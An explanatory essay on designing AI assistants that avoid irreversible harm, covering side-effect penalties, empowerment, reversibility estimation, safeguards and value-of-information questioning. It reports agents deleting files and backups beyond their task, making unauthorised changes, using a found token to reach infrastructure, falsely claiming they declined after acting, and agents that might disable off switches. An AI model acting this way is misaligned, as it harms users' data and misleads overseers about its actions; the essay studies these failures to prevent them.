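The stopping rule is based only on how probable a step is, not on how much harm a mistake would do. With a threshold of 0.5, "delete", which has a probability of 0.8, would count as part of the predictable work. That does little harm in a code editor, where the programmer can reject the suggestion. A file assistant needs a stricter definition of the shared part, such as the steps that help under at least one plausible goal and do no damage under any other.

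### When the goal arrives later

Once the shared part is finished, the assistant has to decide whether to wait or to act on its estimate. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli model this decision as delayed specification, an assistance game in which the person's only action is to reveal their whole reward function at a random step. Until then, the assistant learns nothing new and can't make the person reveal it sooner. The rule it follows during this period is called its prefix policy. Afterwards, it does whatever is best for the goal it now knows.

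The value of a prefix policy, which the assistant follows until the goal arrives, provably has two parts. The first is the reward the assistant collects before the goal arrives, averaged over the plausible goals. The second, called the option value, is how well the assistant can do from the position it has reached by then, averaged over the same goals. If the goal never arrives, or if every position leaves the assistant equally able to serve the plausible goals, it should maximise the average reward. If every position has the same average reward, it should consider only the option value.

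The result is simplest when the chance of learning the goal is the same at every step. Call this chance p, so that the average wait is 1/p steps. The best prefix policy then maximises the discounted sum of:

R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V*(s)]

Here s is the state of the world, such as which files are in the folder. E[R(s)] is the reward for being in that state, averaged over the plausible goals. V*(s) is the total discounted reward the assistant could earn from s if it knew the goal, and E[V*(s)] is its average over the same goals. A reward one step later is normally worth γ times as much, but the prefix policy uses a discount of (1 − p)γ because it has a chance p of ending at each step.

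This formula also makes the problem much easier to solve by turning it into an ordinary decision problem, for which there are efficient methods. Decision problems with a hidden part, like the original one, are very hard in general.

For example, suppose the files are either kept or deleted. The assistant can still delete kept files later, but deletion is final. The person gets 1 per step while the files are in the state they want and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Having the right state from now on is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. If the person wants deletion and the files are still there when the assistant finds out, it loses one step and the total is 9. With a belief of 0.8 in deletion:

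| | Files kept | Files deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step, E[R] | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Value after learning that the person wants deletion | 9 | 10 |
| Value after learning that the person wants the files | 10 | 0 |
| Average value after learning, E[V*] | 9.2 | 8 |

If the goal doesn't arrive on a given step, keeping the files leaves the assistant worse off by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the goal does arrive, keeping them leaves it better off by 9.2 − 8 = 1.2. If p is the chance that the goal arrives on a given step, keeping the files is better when 1.2p > 0.6(1 − p), or when p is above one third. The assistant should therefore keep the files if it expects to wait less than three steps on average, and delete them if it expects to wait longer.

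The threshold depends on the assistant's confidence and on how much the files are worth to someone who wants them:

| Belief in deletion | Value per step of files the person wants | Waiting wins if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 1 | never |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.10 |

If the assistant is 95% confident that the person doesn't want the files, and the stakes are equal, deleting is better than waiting even if the assistant is certain to learn the goal on the next step. Waiting would save files worth 10 one time in twenty, for an average gain of 0.5, but the one-step delay loses 0.95. If wanted files are worth ten times as much, waiting is better whenever the assistant expects to learn the goal within ten steps.

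The row with a value of 5 is close to the original folder table, where a wrong deletion did five times as much harm as a right one did good. In that table, deleting was better than doing nothing at 95% confidence, but the comparison left out what the assistant might learn while it waited. When that is included, waiting is better if p is above 0.31.

In practice, someone has to estimate p, and the assistant's behavior may well affect it. A person who comes back to an untouched folder might explain what they meant straight away, or they might give up and do the job themselves. If the designer sets p too high, the assistant will wait for an answer that isn't coming. The model also leaves out the option of asking, which could get an answer sooner but has drawbacks.

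### Penalties for closing off options

To use the formula, a designer needs a list of plausible goals and their probabilities. Researchers have therefore looked for penalties that don't require such a list but still discourage an agent from closing off options. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the reward for the task. The penalty measures how far the current state is from a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing.

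They use a penalty because a strict ban on irreversible actions would rule out too much. An agent crossing a room can avoid breaking a vase by taking a slightly longer route, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. With the right weight, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large gain from making the omelette.

A simple penalty for being unable to return to the baseline reaches its maximum when the agent breaks one vase, so breaking a hundred adds nothing to it. Krakovna and colleagues showed this problem in a small simulated world where a box blocks the way to a goal. Pushing the box into a corner traps it permanently, while pushing it sideways leaves it movable. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either push, so both get the same penalty, and the agent takes the shorter route, which traps the box.

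Their alternative, relative reachability, considers every state the agent could get to. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can reach state y from state x, from 0 for never to 1 for always. The penalty is the average, over all states s, of:

max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Suppose the drafts can be in the folder, in an archive or deleted, and the time each move takes doesn't affect the penalty. If the assistant archives them, it can still reach all three states, so the penalty is 0. If it deletes them, it can no longer reach two of the three, so the penalty is 2/3.

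The relative reachability penalty grows with the amount of damage, although not always by much. If each draft is either kept or deleted, every deletion halves the number of combinations the assistant can still reach. The penalty is 0.5 for deleting one draft, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten, so once the assistant has deleted one draft, deleting all the rest adds at most another 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about, perhaps learned from human feedback. That would help here, but the assistant would again need to know something about what people want.

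Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions next to its main one. For each of these, the agent works out how well it could do after taking an action and how well it could do after a step of doing nothing. The penalty adds up the differences:

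penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could earn under auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. The agent divides the penalty by the total it could earn after doing nothing, multiplies the result by a weight λ, and subtracts it from the main reward.

In the two-state example, suppose the auxiliary goals are "files kept" and "files deleted", and the agent judges each action by the state it leads to. Deleting the files lowers the attainable value of "kept" from 10 to 0 and raises that of "deleted" from 9 to 10. The sizes of these changes, 10 and 1, add up to a penalty of 11. Dividing by 19, the sum of the two original values, gives about 0.58, so the agent deletes the files only if the main reward for doing so exceeds 0.58λ.

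Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues generated them by assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1, and in one of their tests five such goals were enough to prevent the side effect. Their explanation is that a destructive action usually interferes with many goals at once. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with everything that needs a clean floor, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will often protect its ability to pursue the right one too. This matters early on because an assistant may be able to avoid ruining a goal that its designer forgot to list, even though it can never learn that goal.

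The penalty counts gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that expects its operators to switch it off can achieve almost nothing under any goal. Disabling the switch would increase what it can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

λ has to be set by trial and error. When it was above 1 in these tests, the agent never completed the task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and the agent could then no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. When λ was very small, the side effects came back. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful.

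### What "doing nothing" means

Both penalties compare the world with a baseline, and a poor choice of baseline can make an agent behave strangely. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer who will eat it. If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, eating the dish counts as an irreversible change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it. A file assistant with this baseline might stop a colleague from deleting their own drafts.

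The baseline could instead be the world in which the agent never acted. Suppose the belt now carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent takes it off the belt, collects the reward, and then puts it back so that it breaks. With files, the agent would rescue a draft from the bin on request and then return it to the bin.

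Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step avoids both problems. The agent receives a penalty for a change only once, when it makes the change, and has no reason to reverse it later. Because some effects take time to appear, the agent also has to predict what will follow from the action and from doing nothing. Otherwise it could put a vase on the belt and receive no penalty when the vase breaks.

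Turner and colleagues compared seven agents in five small grid worlds, which tested whether an agent trapped a crate, bumped into a person, disabled its off switch, undid its own rescue of a vase, or blocked a pallet that was already moving. Only the full version of their method got the best result in all five, and each variant that changed one design choice failed at least one test. But the full version had a perfect model of its world. A version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test because it compared only the next step and missed the delayed effect of disabling the switch.

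The step-by-step baseline still assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. An agent driving the car would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a baseline is hard to define for every task.

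Waiting can do similar damage in an office. Suppose the old drafts are in a temporary folder that empties itself at midnight. An assistant that lets this happen receives no penalty, because the loss is part of the baseline. If it copies the drafts somewhere safe, it changes what it can achieve later, and attainable utility preservation penalises it for that. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising every change, including improvements, can hinder changes people would welcome. A builder should therefore check what would happen if the assistant did nothing before treating inaction as safe.

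### A test with later corrections

The 2019 experiments checked whether agents avoided particular side effects. In their later paper, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli measured how well a cautious agent could serve a goal it learned only halfway through. They reused two of the grid worlds, the one with the crate and the one with the pacing person. A standard agent pursued the stated reward for reaching a square. The cautious agent had the same reward plus the attainable utility penalty, which used 20 random auxiliary goals.

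Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the correction came at step 10. An agent's score was the reward it had earned under the true goal before the correction, plus the most it could earn from its position afterwards. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 random goals. They also tried a goal that rewarded reaching the square but penalised the side effect, and then the exact reverse of that goal.

| | World with a crate | World with a person |
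|---|---|---|
| Random goals on which the cautious agent scored higher | 780 of 1,000 | 493 of 1,000 |
| Its mean advantage on random goals | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Its median advantage on random goals | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Its advantage when the side effect was bad | 472 | 495 |
| Its advantage under the reverse of that goal | −2 | −20 |

In the crate world, caution helped on most goals. In the other world, it made no difference on a typical goal, and the average benefit was positive only because caution helped a lot on a few goals. The researchers don't know why the two worlds differ. On goals that reflect what people would plausibly want, the cautious agent did far better when the side effect mattered and lost very little when the true goal was the opposite.

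These conditions favoured the method. The random test goals came from the same distribution as the auxiliary goals, although the agent never saw the test goals. Real preferences don't look like random numbers attached to the squares of a grid. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli showed that a reward of a similar form solves the delayed specification problem, but they didn't prove that attainable utility preservation itself solves it.

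The exact form of relative reachability is also hard to compute in large worlds, because it compares every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues say this is unworkable in anything more complex than a grid world. Even a folder of 36 drafts, each either kept or deleted, has about 69 billion states.

### Options for the assistant or for the person

These penalties preserve the agent's options, which may differ from the person's. Suppose an assistant moves the drafts into an encrypted archive that only it can open. It has kept nearly all its options, since it can restore or delete the drafts whenever the person asks, but the person can no longer read them without its help. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that an agent that tries to keep as many options as possible may even prevent people from correcting it.

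*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed protecting the person's options directly. When there are too many possible goals to infer the right one, or nobody can list them, the assistant tries to increase the person's empowerment, meaning their control over their surroundings. Ellis and colleagues built their coding assistant on the same idea.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures empowerment by how much information the person's current action gives about what happens later. For example, if a person is equally likely to keep or delete a draft, and the draft ends up however they choose, their action gives one bit of information about the outcome. If the assistant has already deleted the draft, the person's action can't change the outcome, so the measure is zero.

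The paper tests this in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated person as the cook. In a cramped kitchen, the empowering assistant scored an average of 91, against 39 for an assistant that inferred the cook's reward function and 69 for one that acted at random. In another kitchen, it learned to wait for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then add another, even though a second pot was nearly full. No real people took part, so it's unclear how well this would work with someone less predictable.

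The method calculates empowerment from how the person currently behaves, which makes it practical to estimate but gives no value to options the person never uses. Deleting a draft that someone hasn't opened in months would appear to take almost nothing from them, even if they need it later. The paper's proof that empowerment helps people earn more reward also assumes that their goals are spread evenly over all possible states. In the folder example, a wish to keep every other draft would get as much weight as a wish to keep them all.

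People don't always want more options, either. The paper gives the example of a family deciding to have a child. They will have fewer choices of holiday afterwards, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them for that reason. Someone who asks for confidential drafts to be destroyed wants to lose the option of reading them again, so an assistant that quietly keeps a copy has failed them. Keeping options open makes sense while the assistant is unsure of the person's goal, but not after the person has made a clear and considered choice.

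An assistant's actions can also affect the options of people other than the one it is helping. The paper assumes that the assistant helps one person, but it warns designers to consider who gains control. For example, if the assistant deletes a draft from a shared folder, that may suit the person who asked, but a colleague who was editing the draft may lose their work.

### Side effects in language-model agents

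Nobody can calculate exact attainable values for an agent that works with email, calendars and code. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the attainable utility penalty but replaces the values with scores from overseers, such as smaller models or simple checks. The penalty's weight, λ, rises after a harmful action and falls after safe ones, so that the long-run rate of harm settles at a level the user has chosen. The user no longer has to guess λ, but the guarantee covers only the long-run average. Early on, harm may have to occur before the system becomes cautious enough.

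Another approach is to compare an agent's actions with what the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a test of 201 office tasks, each with a list of the changes the request permits. A program checks every change the agent made against the list. For instance, if the user asks for a reply to a customer's email, the agent may not comment on a linked internal ticket. This method doesn't require working out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but someone has to write the list for every task.

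Eleven language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted each task once. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in about half of those runs someone outside the workspace could see the change. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and it sometimes differed widely between models that completed similar numbers of tasks.

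The ambiguous tasks are closest to the folder example. In one, the user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when the thread contains two messages from Alice with that subject. Every model was instructed to ask a short question when a request was ambiguous. The models changed something anyway in 38.8% of these runs, compared with 8.4% of the other runs. This happened most often, in 76.1% of runs, when the ambiguity involved linked items such as email threads or recurring meetings. When the items were independent, it happened in 10.6%.

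The paper also reports that 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. This overstates the problem for clear requests, because it includes ambiguous tasks, which had no required end state and automatically counted as successes. Without them, the figure is 4.1%, still a lot for an assistant that handles dozens of requests a day.

The test records only whether a change was authorised, not how much harm it did or whether anyone could undo it. In an ambiguous task, any change the assistant makes before asking a question counts as a violation. An assistant that labelled both of Alice's emails for review and then asked which one to forward would fail, just like one that forwarded the wrong email. To pass this test, a builder would have to limit the shared part to reading, searching and drawing up a list. In practice, adding a label may be just as sensible if the user is happy for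 the assistant to do so.

Better general ability may not be enough to make agents hold back. *AgentAbstain* (2026) finds that language-model agents' ability to recognise when they shouldn't act grows largely independently of their ability to complete tasks. Training doesn't always teach this skill either. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained versions learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant. *AgentAbstain* also describes agents that take an irreversible action and then tell the user they declined to act. A builder therefore has to check the record of an agent's actions, rather than rely on its final message, to find out whether the user still has a choice.

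## Checking whether an action can be undone

An action is reversible if the person can undo its effects with no more trouble than they would accept. In the folder example, the assistant could move the drafts to a bin instead of deleting them permanently. Suppose this is worth the full 10 to someone who wants deletion and −1 to someone who wanted an archive and has to restore the drafts. At the starting belief of 0.8, using the bin is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7.8, against −2 for permanent deletion. That is almost as good as the 8 from proposing deletion to a person who never errs, and it interrupts no one. If the person misjudges more than about one proposal in ninety, using the bin is better.

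This assumes that the drafts are still in the bin when the person looks for them. If the bin empties after 30 days and the person only notices in March, the loss is 50 after all. If f is the chance of that happening to someone who wanted an archive, using the bin is worth 7.8 − 9.8f. That is still more than archiving, which is worth 2, unless f is above about 0.59.

### The check

Before acting, the assistant can work through four steps:

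1. List exactly what the action touches. This means tracing every link and wildcard to the real files, then comparing their number and location with the request. Names are a poor guide. Owain.Codes (2026), in *Cleaning Up After Claude Worktrees*, describes a script that removed leftover database copies by matching the start of their names. After the developer renamed the main database, the script missed the older copies. The new version tags the databases it owns. The old script left too much behind, but a name match can just as easily select too much.
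2. Find a copy that the assistant can't change or delete. A backup in the same folder, or one that the same password opens, doesn't count. The copy also has to be recent, and someone should have tried restoring from it.
3. Work out who else will see the effect before anyone reverses it. Restoring a report doesn't help a colleague who found it missing and sent the client last month's version.
4. Estimate how long undoing would take and who would do the work. The assistant can take 36 drafts out of a bin in seconds. If the person would have to rewrite them, the action is irreversible for practical purposes, even though the drafts could exist again one day.

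If the assistant can't complete one of these steps, it should treat the action as irreversible.

Software can't undo some effects. Deleting a sent message from the recipient's mailbox doesn't make them forget it, and they may already have acted on it. Disclosing a password is less serious, because the person can change it and make the old one useless. They can't do the same with a medical diagnosis or the price in a confidential bid, so the assistant has to check before it sends anything like that.

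An assistant or robot also needs to check whether the steps it takes to undo a mistake can themselves be undone. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent, trying to undo an earlier error, wiped a developer's home directory that it had mistaken for a temporary backup.

### Three losses in late 2026

An assistant can delete the wrong files because it doesn't know what the person wants, or because it doesn't know what its command will do. Asking the person helps with the first problem but often not with the second, because the person approves the assistant's description of the command, and the description is wrong.

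In September 2026, a developer using the coding agent Claude Code on Windows lost about 48,000 files in 103 seconds. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account, based on the developer's own analysis. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. But the mirror contained 614 directory junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them and erased the working project they led to.

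The script's log lists 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were files in the old mirror. The developer counts the other 48,218 as live files. The script also damaged the folder where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. The script had finished by the time the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

The agent knew what the developer wanted but not how its script treated junctions. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the instructions even said to modify only the copy and leave the original alone. If the agent had asked "May I delete the old mirror?", the developer would have said yes.

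A dry run, which lists what a command would delete without deleting it, could have caught this, because the total would have been more than seven times the size of the mirror. The individual paths might still have looked fine, since a file reached through a junction can appear to be inside the mirror, so the dry run has to show each file's real location. Limiting write access to the mirror would also have worked if the system enforced the limit on real locations. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files commands can reach, but Antipov notes that it doesn't support Windows without WSL2, a way of running Linux inside Windows.

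The second loss happened in November 2026, when William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026) reports that Baude came back to a message admitting that Claude had deleted his autumn 2026 syllabus and his 2023 constitutional law notes. Claude had found one wrong cross-reference but hadn't made the edits. It suggested restoring the files through Dropbox, the online storage service, and Baude got everything back.

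Nobody has published the cause. Cross lists a misread instruction, a fault in the file tools and overly broad permissions as possibilities. Uncertainty about Baude's preferences seems an unlikely explanation, since a request to renumber pages gives no reason to delete a syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes the agent's apology, which blamed its own "carelessness" but didn't identify what went wrong. Whatever the cause, the syllabus would have been safe if the agent had been given write access to the old notes alone, but only a saved version could have protected the notes themselves. Dropbox's version history worked because the agent couldn't reach it. An ordinary synchronised copy might not have worked, since synchronising can copy a deletion too.

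The third loss turned out not to involve AI. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* cited unnamed sources who said that an AI agent had wiped the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. Gil (2026) repeated the claim in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*. Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found that a person had deleted the series by mistake and that the backup had failed. The loss is therefore not evidence about what AI agents know.

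The incident shows why the check includes how much time and work it would take to undo an action. The raw footage survived, so the production company could edit the series again. But *Aftonbladet* put the loss at hundreds of days of work, according to Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), and the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027. A test restore before the deletion could have revealed that the backup was faulty.

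Other reports resemble the September case. Gizmochina (2026) describes a developer who asked OpenAI's Codex for a script to remove Python's cache folders. A misplaced escape character around a quotation mark made the script erase the whole drive. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user describes asking the agent to delete "unnecessary files" in a project directory, after which it began deleting files across the C: drive. "Unnecessary" is vague, but the request was clearly limited to files in the project.

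These reports can't show which kind of ignorance is more common, because a wiped drive makes the news, while a draft deleted by an assistant that misunderstood a request usually doesn't. In the test of office tasks described earlier, ambiguous requests often led to unauthorised changes, so builders need to protect against both kinds.

### Learning from the order of events

The check depends on someone knowing how the software behaves. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) proposed that an agent could estimate reversibility from experience instead. The method takes pairs of situations from records of past activity and trains a model to predict which came first. If two situations occur in either order, the agent can probably get from either one to the other. If one always comes first, the step between them is probably irreversible. The records already contain the order, so nobody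 has to label actions as reversible or irreversible.

Suppose an office's records contain 200 pairs in which a draft is in the folder at one moment and in the archive at another. The folder came first in 110 pairs and the archive in 90. The model should give "folder first" a probability of about 0.55, which suggests that people move drafts in both directions. When the draft exists at one moment and is permanently gone at the other, the model should give "exists first" a probability close to 1.

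This estimate can reduce an agent's reward for steps that look irreversible while it explores, or let it reject such steps and choose others while it acts. Grinsztajn and colleagues produced agents that never failed and caused no side effects in simple simulated tasks, even without access to the reward function. They also tested the approach on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which pushing a box into a corner can make the level impossible to finish.

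*Learning to Undo* (2025) lists four weaknesses of this method, including its fixed window of time and its single threshold. The model compares only situations within the window. If the window is one day and people usually restore files from the bin after a week, the model misses those restorations and treats moving a file to the bin as permanent. The method also uses a single threshold to decide which actions to block, and designers have to retune it for each environment. Renaming a file might score 0.8 for irreversibility just because people rarely change a name back. A threshold of 0.7 would block this harmless action, but raising it to 0.9 might let through a deletion that was rare in the model's data.

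*Learning to Undo* replaces the order model with a running estimate of reversibility. The designer can lengthen or shorten the estimate's horizon without retraining. The method also adds an explicit rollback step, which a file assistant could use only if it had saved the earlier state.

In office work, the order of events shows what people did, which may differ from what they could have done. If nobody has ever retrieved an archived draft, archiving looks as final as deletion. The estimate also covers only what the records describe. If an assistant sends an email and then deletes it from every folder, the mailbox can return to its earlier state even though the recipient has read the message. The score doesn't measure harm either, so permanently deleting an empty file could score the same as permanently deleting a contract.

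The model also needs examples of irreversible actions that someone has actually taken, which a builder can collect in a disposable copy of the workspace. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a separate classifier to recognise when the agent's current state is irreversible. This is useful when a robot has dropped an object out of its reach, because a person can pick it up, but it would detect a deleted draft too late to prevent the loss.

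### When the person's goal changes

Someone who wants drafts deleted today may want them back next month. An assistant that expects such changes would presumably avoid irreversible actions. *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal* (Mayer, 2024), a master's-level study at MIT, tested this idea in assistance games with only two or four locations. The goal moves between locations over time, and an irreversible action permanently removes a route between them.

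The results partly contradict the intuition. When the simulated person acted randomly or only approximately optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions as the goal moved more often. When the person acted optimally, the robot rarely took any.

One possible explanation is that an option is worth less if the person can't use it well before their goal changes again. Suppose a person wants a draft either visible or hidden, and this wish flips each night with probability q. Every evening the assistant sets the draft to match that day's wish, so the setting is right the next day with probability 1 − q. If the assistant deletes the draft instead, the draft stays hidden forever, which is right half the time in the long run. Each correct day counts as 1, and 0.2 is subtracted for each day the draft is kept, to account for storage and attention. Keeping the draft is better if 1 − q − 0.2 is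 more than 0.5, that is, if q is below 0.3.

If the person clicks the wrong button one day in five, the draft is right with probability 0.8 − 0.6q, and keeping it is better only if q is below about 0.17. An assistant with this model deletes sooner when the person changes their mind more often, and sooner still when the person also makes mistakes.

Mayer's games are far simpler than an office, and this calculation leaves out the possibility that a missing draft does serious harm. Even so, a builder can't assume that telling an assistant to expect changing preferences will make it careful. The people who often change their minds and click the wrong button are also the ones who most need to be able to undo an action. For them, a fixed rule to keep the copy is safer than letting the assistant decide each time.

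### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Main cost | What it covers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The person has to read and send it | Messages, posts and edits | The person sends it unread |
| Snapshot | Storage, and time to restore | Anything the snapshot contains | It is out of date, incomplete or within the agent's reach |
| Dry run | Extra time and someone to read the list | Commands with predictable effects | The real command behaves differently |
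| Small first batch | A pause before the rest | Mistakes that recur across many items | The first items happen to be harmless |
| Delayed execution | Every action takes longer | Any action that can wait | Nobody looks before the delay ends |
| Restricted permissions | Setup, and some blocked work | Everything outside the permitted area | The limits are too broad, or the agent finds another way in |

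Snapshots protect against both kinds of ignorance because they work whatever caused the loss. But an agent that can delete the data can often delete the snapshots too. *Claude Code deletes developers’ production setup, including its database and snapshots* (NewMaxx, 2026) shares a report of two and a half years of records being lost this way. Cross describes a similar incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent reportedly deleted both the production data and the backups.

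Version control also protects only work that someone has saved to it. *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* (2026) describes three users who lost changes they hadn't saved to Git when Claude Code ran Git commands. Recovery software is an unreliable fallback. Docker, which makes tools for isolating software, describes a case in which the solid-state drive had already cleared the space that the deleted files had occupied.

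A dry run takes little effort and addresses the kind of error that approval tends to miss. It lists the files a command would affect, but it is useful only if the real command acts on the same list. If the script searches for files again, or a variable has changed in the meantime, the list is no longer reliable. Testing can also cause data loss. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes that deletion to a collision between variables. Tests of destructive commands therefore belong in a workspace that contains nothing of value.

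Trying a small batch first catches common mistakes more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a colleague is still editing two of 36 drafts, and the assistant moves five of the 36 at random before pausing. The batch has only about a 26% chance of including at least one of those two. If half the drafts shouldn't be moved, the chance of including at least one of them rises to about 98%. Someone also has to look at the batch and notice any mistakes. Scripts usually work through one folder at a time, so their first few items are less informative than a random selection.

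A delay before acting gives the person time to cancel. This is particularly useful for messages, because a backup can't undo sending them. The September script deleted about 540 files a second, too fast for anyone to intervene. But a ten-minute delay wouldn't have helped Baude, who was at lunch. If the person is away, the AI should wait until they return before acting, unless waiting would do damage.

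Permissions are the only one of these safeguards that can stop a command from reaching the wrong files even if both the assistant and the person misunderstand it. Cross recommends enforcing them in the file system and granting write access only to the files a task needs. They can be inconvenient to set up, and gentic.news noted in May 2026 that Claude Code's sandbox was still optional. They also fail if credentials are left where the assistant can find them. In the PocketOS case, the agent was working on a test environment when it found a token that gave it access to the company's infrastructure.

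Permissions also don't determine what an assistant should do within the area it is allowed to change. An assistant that tidies a project folder needs write access to the folder, so it can delete the wrong drafts. A builder could limit the assistant to that folder, replace permanent deletion with a bin, and keep version history under an account the assistant can't use. If the person then asks it to send the drafts to a client, it should prepare the email but not send it until the person has checked the recipient and the attachments.

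## Deciding whether to ask or to proceed

An assistant has less reason to interrupt a person with a question when a wrong guess would be easy to correct, such as when deleted files go to a bin, an earlier version is saved, or an email is left unsent. Reading and answering a question takes time, so it is worth asking only if the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify that time.

### What an answer is worth

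Suppose the assistant is about to delete the old drafts permanently, it still puts the probability that the person wants this at 0.8, and the person's answer would tell it which action is right. If it asks, it will then take the right action, so the result is worth 10 minus the burden of the question. Deleting without asking has a 0.2 chance of being wrong, which would leave the person 60 worse off than the right action. That is an average loss of 0.2 × 60 = 12, so asking is better as long as the burden of the question is less than 12.

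Suppose the person can correct a wrong deletion by restoring the drafts and moving them to the archive, and this work counts as a loss of 3. The average loss from going ahead falls to 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If a question counts as a loss of 1, the assistant should ask before the permanent deletion but go ahead with the correctable one, even though its belief is the same in both cases.

The rule is to ask when:

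cost of the question < chance of being wrong × loss from being wrong

This compares asking with only one action, and the assistant may have a better one. In the original table, archiving without asking is worth 2, while deleting is worth −2. The value of information is how much the answer is expected to add to the best choice the assistant could make without it. For the permanent deletion, that is 10 − 2 = 8. If asking reduces the value by 9, it is still better than deleting, but archiving is better than both. For the correctable deletion, going ahead is already the best choice, at 9.4, so the value of information stays at 0.6.

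The figure of 0.6 assumes that the person always notices the mistake in time. If one wrong deletion in twenty goes unnoticed until the drafts are gone for good, the average loss from a wrong deletion rises from 3 to 5.85, and the value of asking rises to 1.17. Asking is then worthwhile even if the question itself counts as a loss of 1. If the person instead answers wrongly one time in ten, the value of asking falls from 8 to 6 for the permanent deletion and from 0.6 to 0.3 for the correctable one.

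One answer can also cover many actions. Suppose the assistant will tidy twenty similar folders before the person next looks at them, and will make a correctable deletion in each. If the person wants the same thing in every folder, a single question is well worth asking, because the expected loss from proceeding without it is 20 × 0.6 = 12, and the loss from asking is only 1.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) restates a standard result from decision theory. Leaving aside the time and effort involved, asking a question can't lower the expected value of the assistant's best action, as long as the assistant updates its belief correctly and the same actions remain available, because it can always ignore the answer. But if it would do the same thing whatever the person said, the answer is worth nothing. An assistant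 can check this before it asks by listing the likely answers and what it would do after each one.

### Certainty and better decisions

Many systems choose the question they expect to reduce their uncertainty most, and stop asking once they are confident enough. They usually measure uncertainty as entropy. With two possible goals, entropy is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when the assistant is sure which is right. A question's expected information gain is how much its answer would lower the entropy on average.

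In the folder example, the most uncertain belief isn't the one at which an answer is worth most:

| Belief in "delete" | Uncertainty, in bits | Value of an answer if deletion is permanent | Value if the person can correct either mistake for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 8 | 0.6 |
| 0.86 | 0.58 | 8.4 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

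At 0.5, the assistant would archive the drafts if it couldn't ask, and at worst it would move some clutter. At 0.86, archiving and deleting look about equally good, and each has a substantial expected loss. The assistant therefore has more to gain from an answer at 0.86 than at 0.5, even though it is more certain.

Choosing questions by information gain can also lead an assistant to ask the wrong one. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the person likes files sorted by date or by name, and thinks each equally likely. Asking about this would remove one bit of uncertainty, while asking about the drafts would remove only 0.72 bits. An assistant that maximises information gain would therefore ask about the sort order, which the person can change with one click, and leave the drafts for later.

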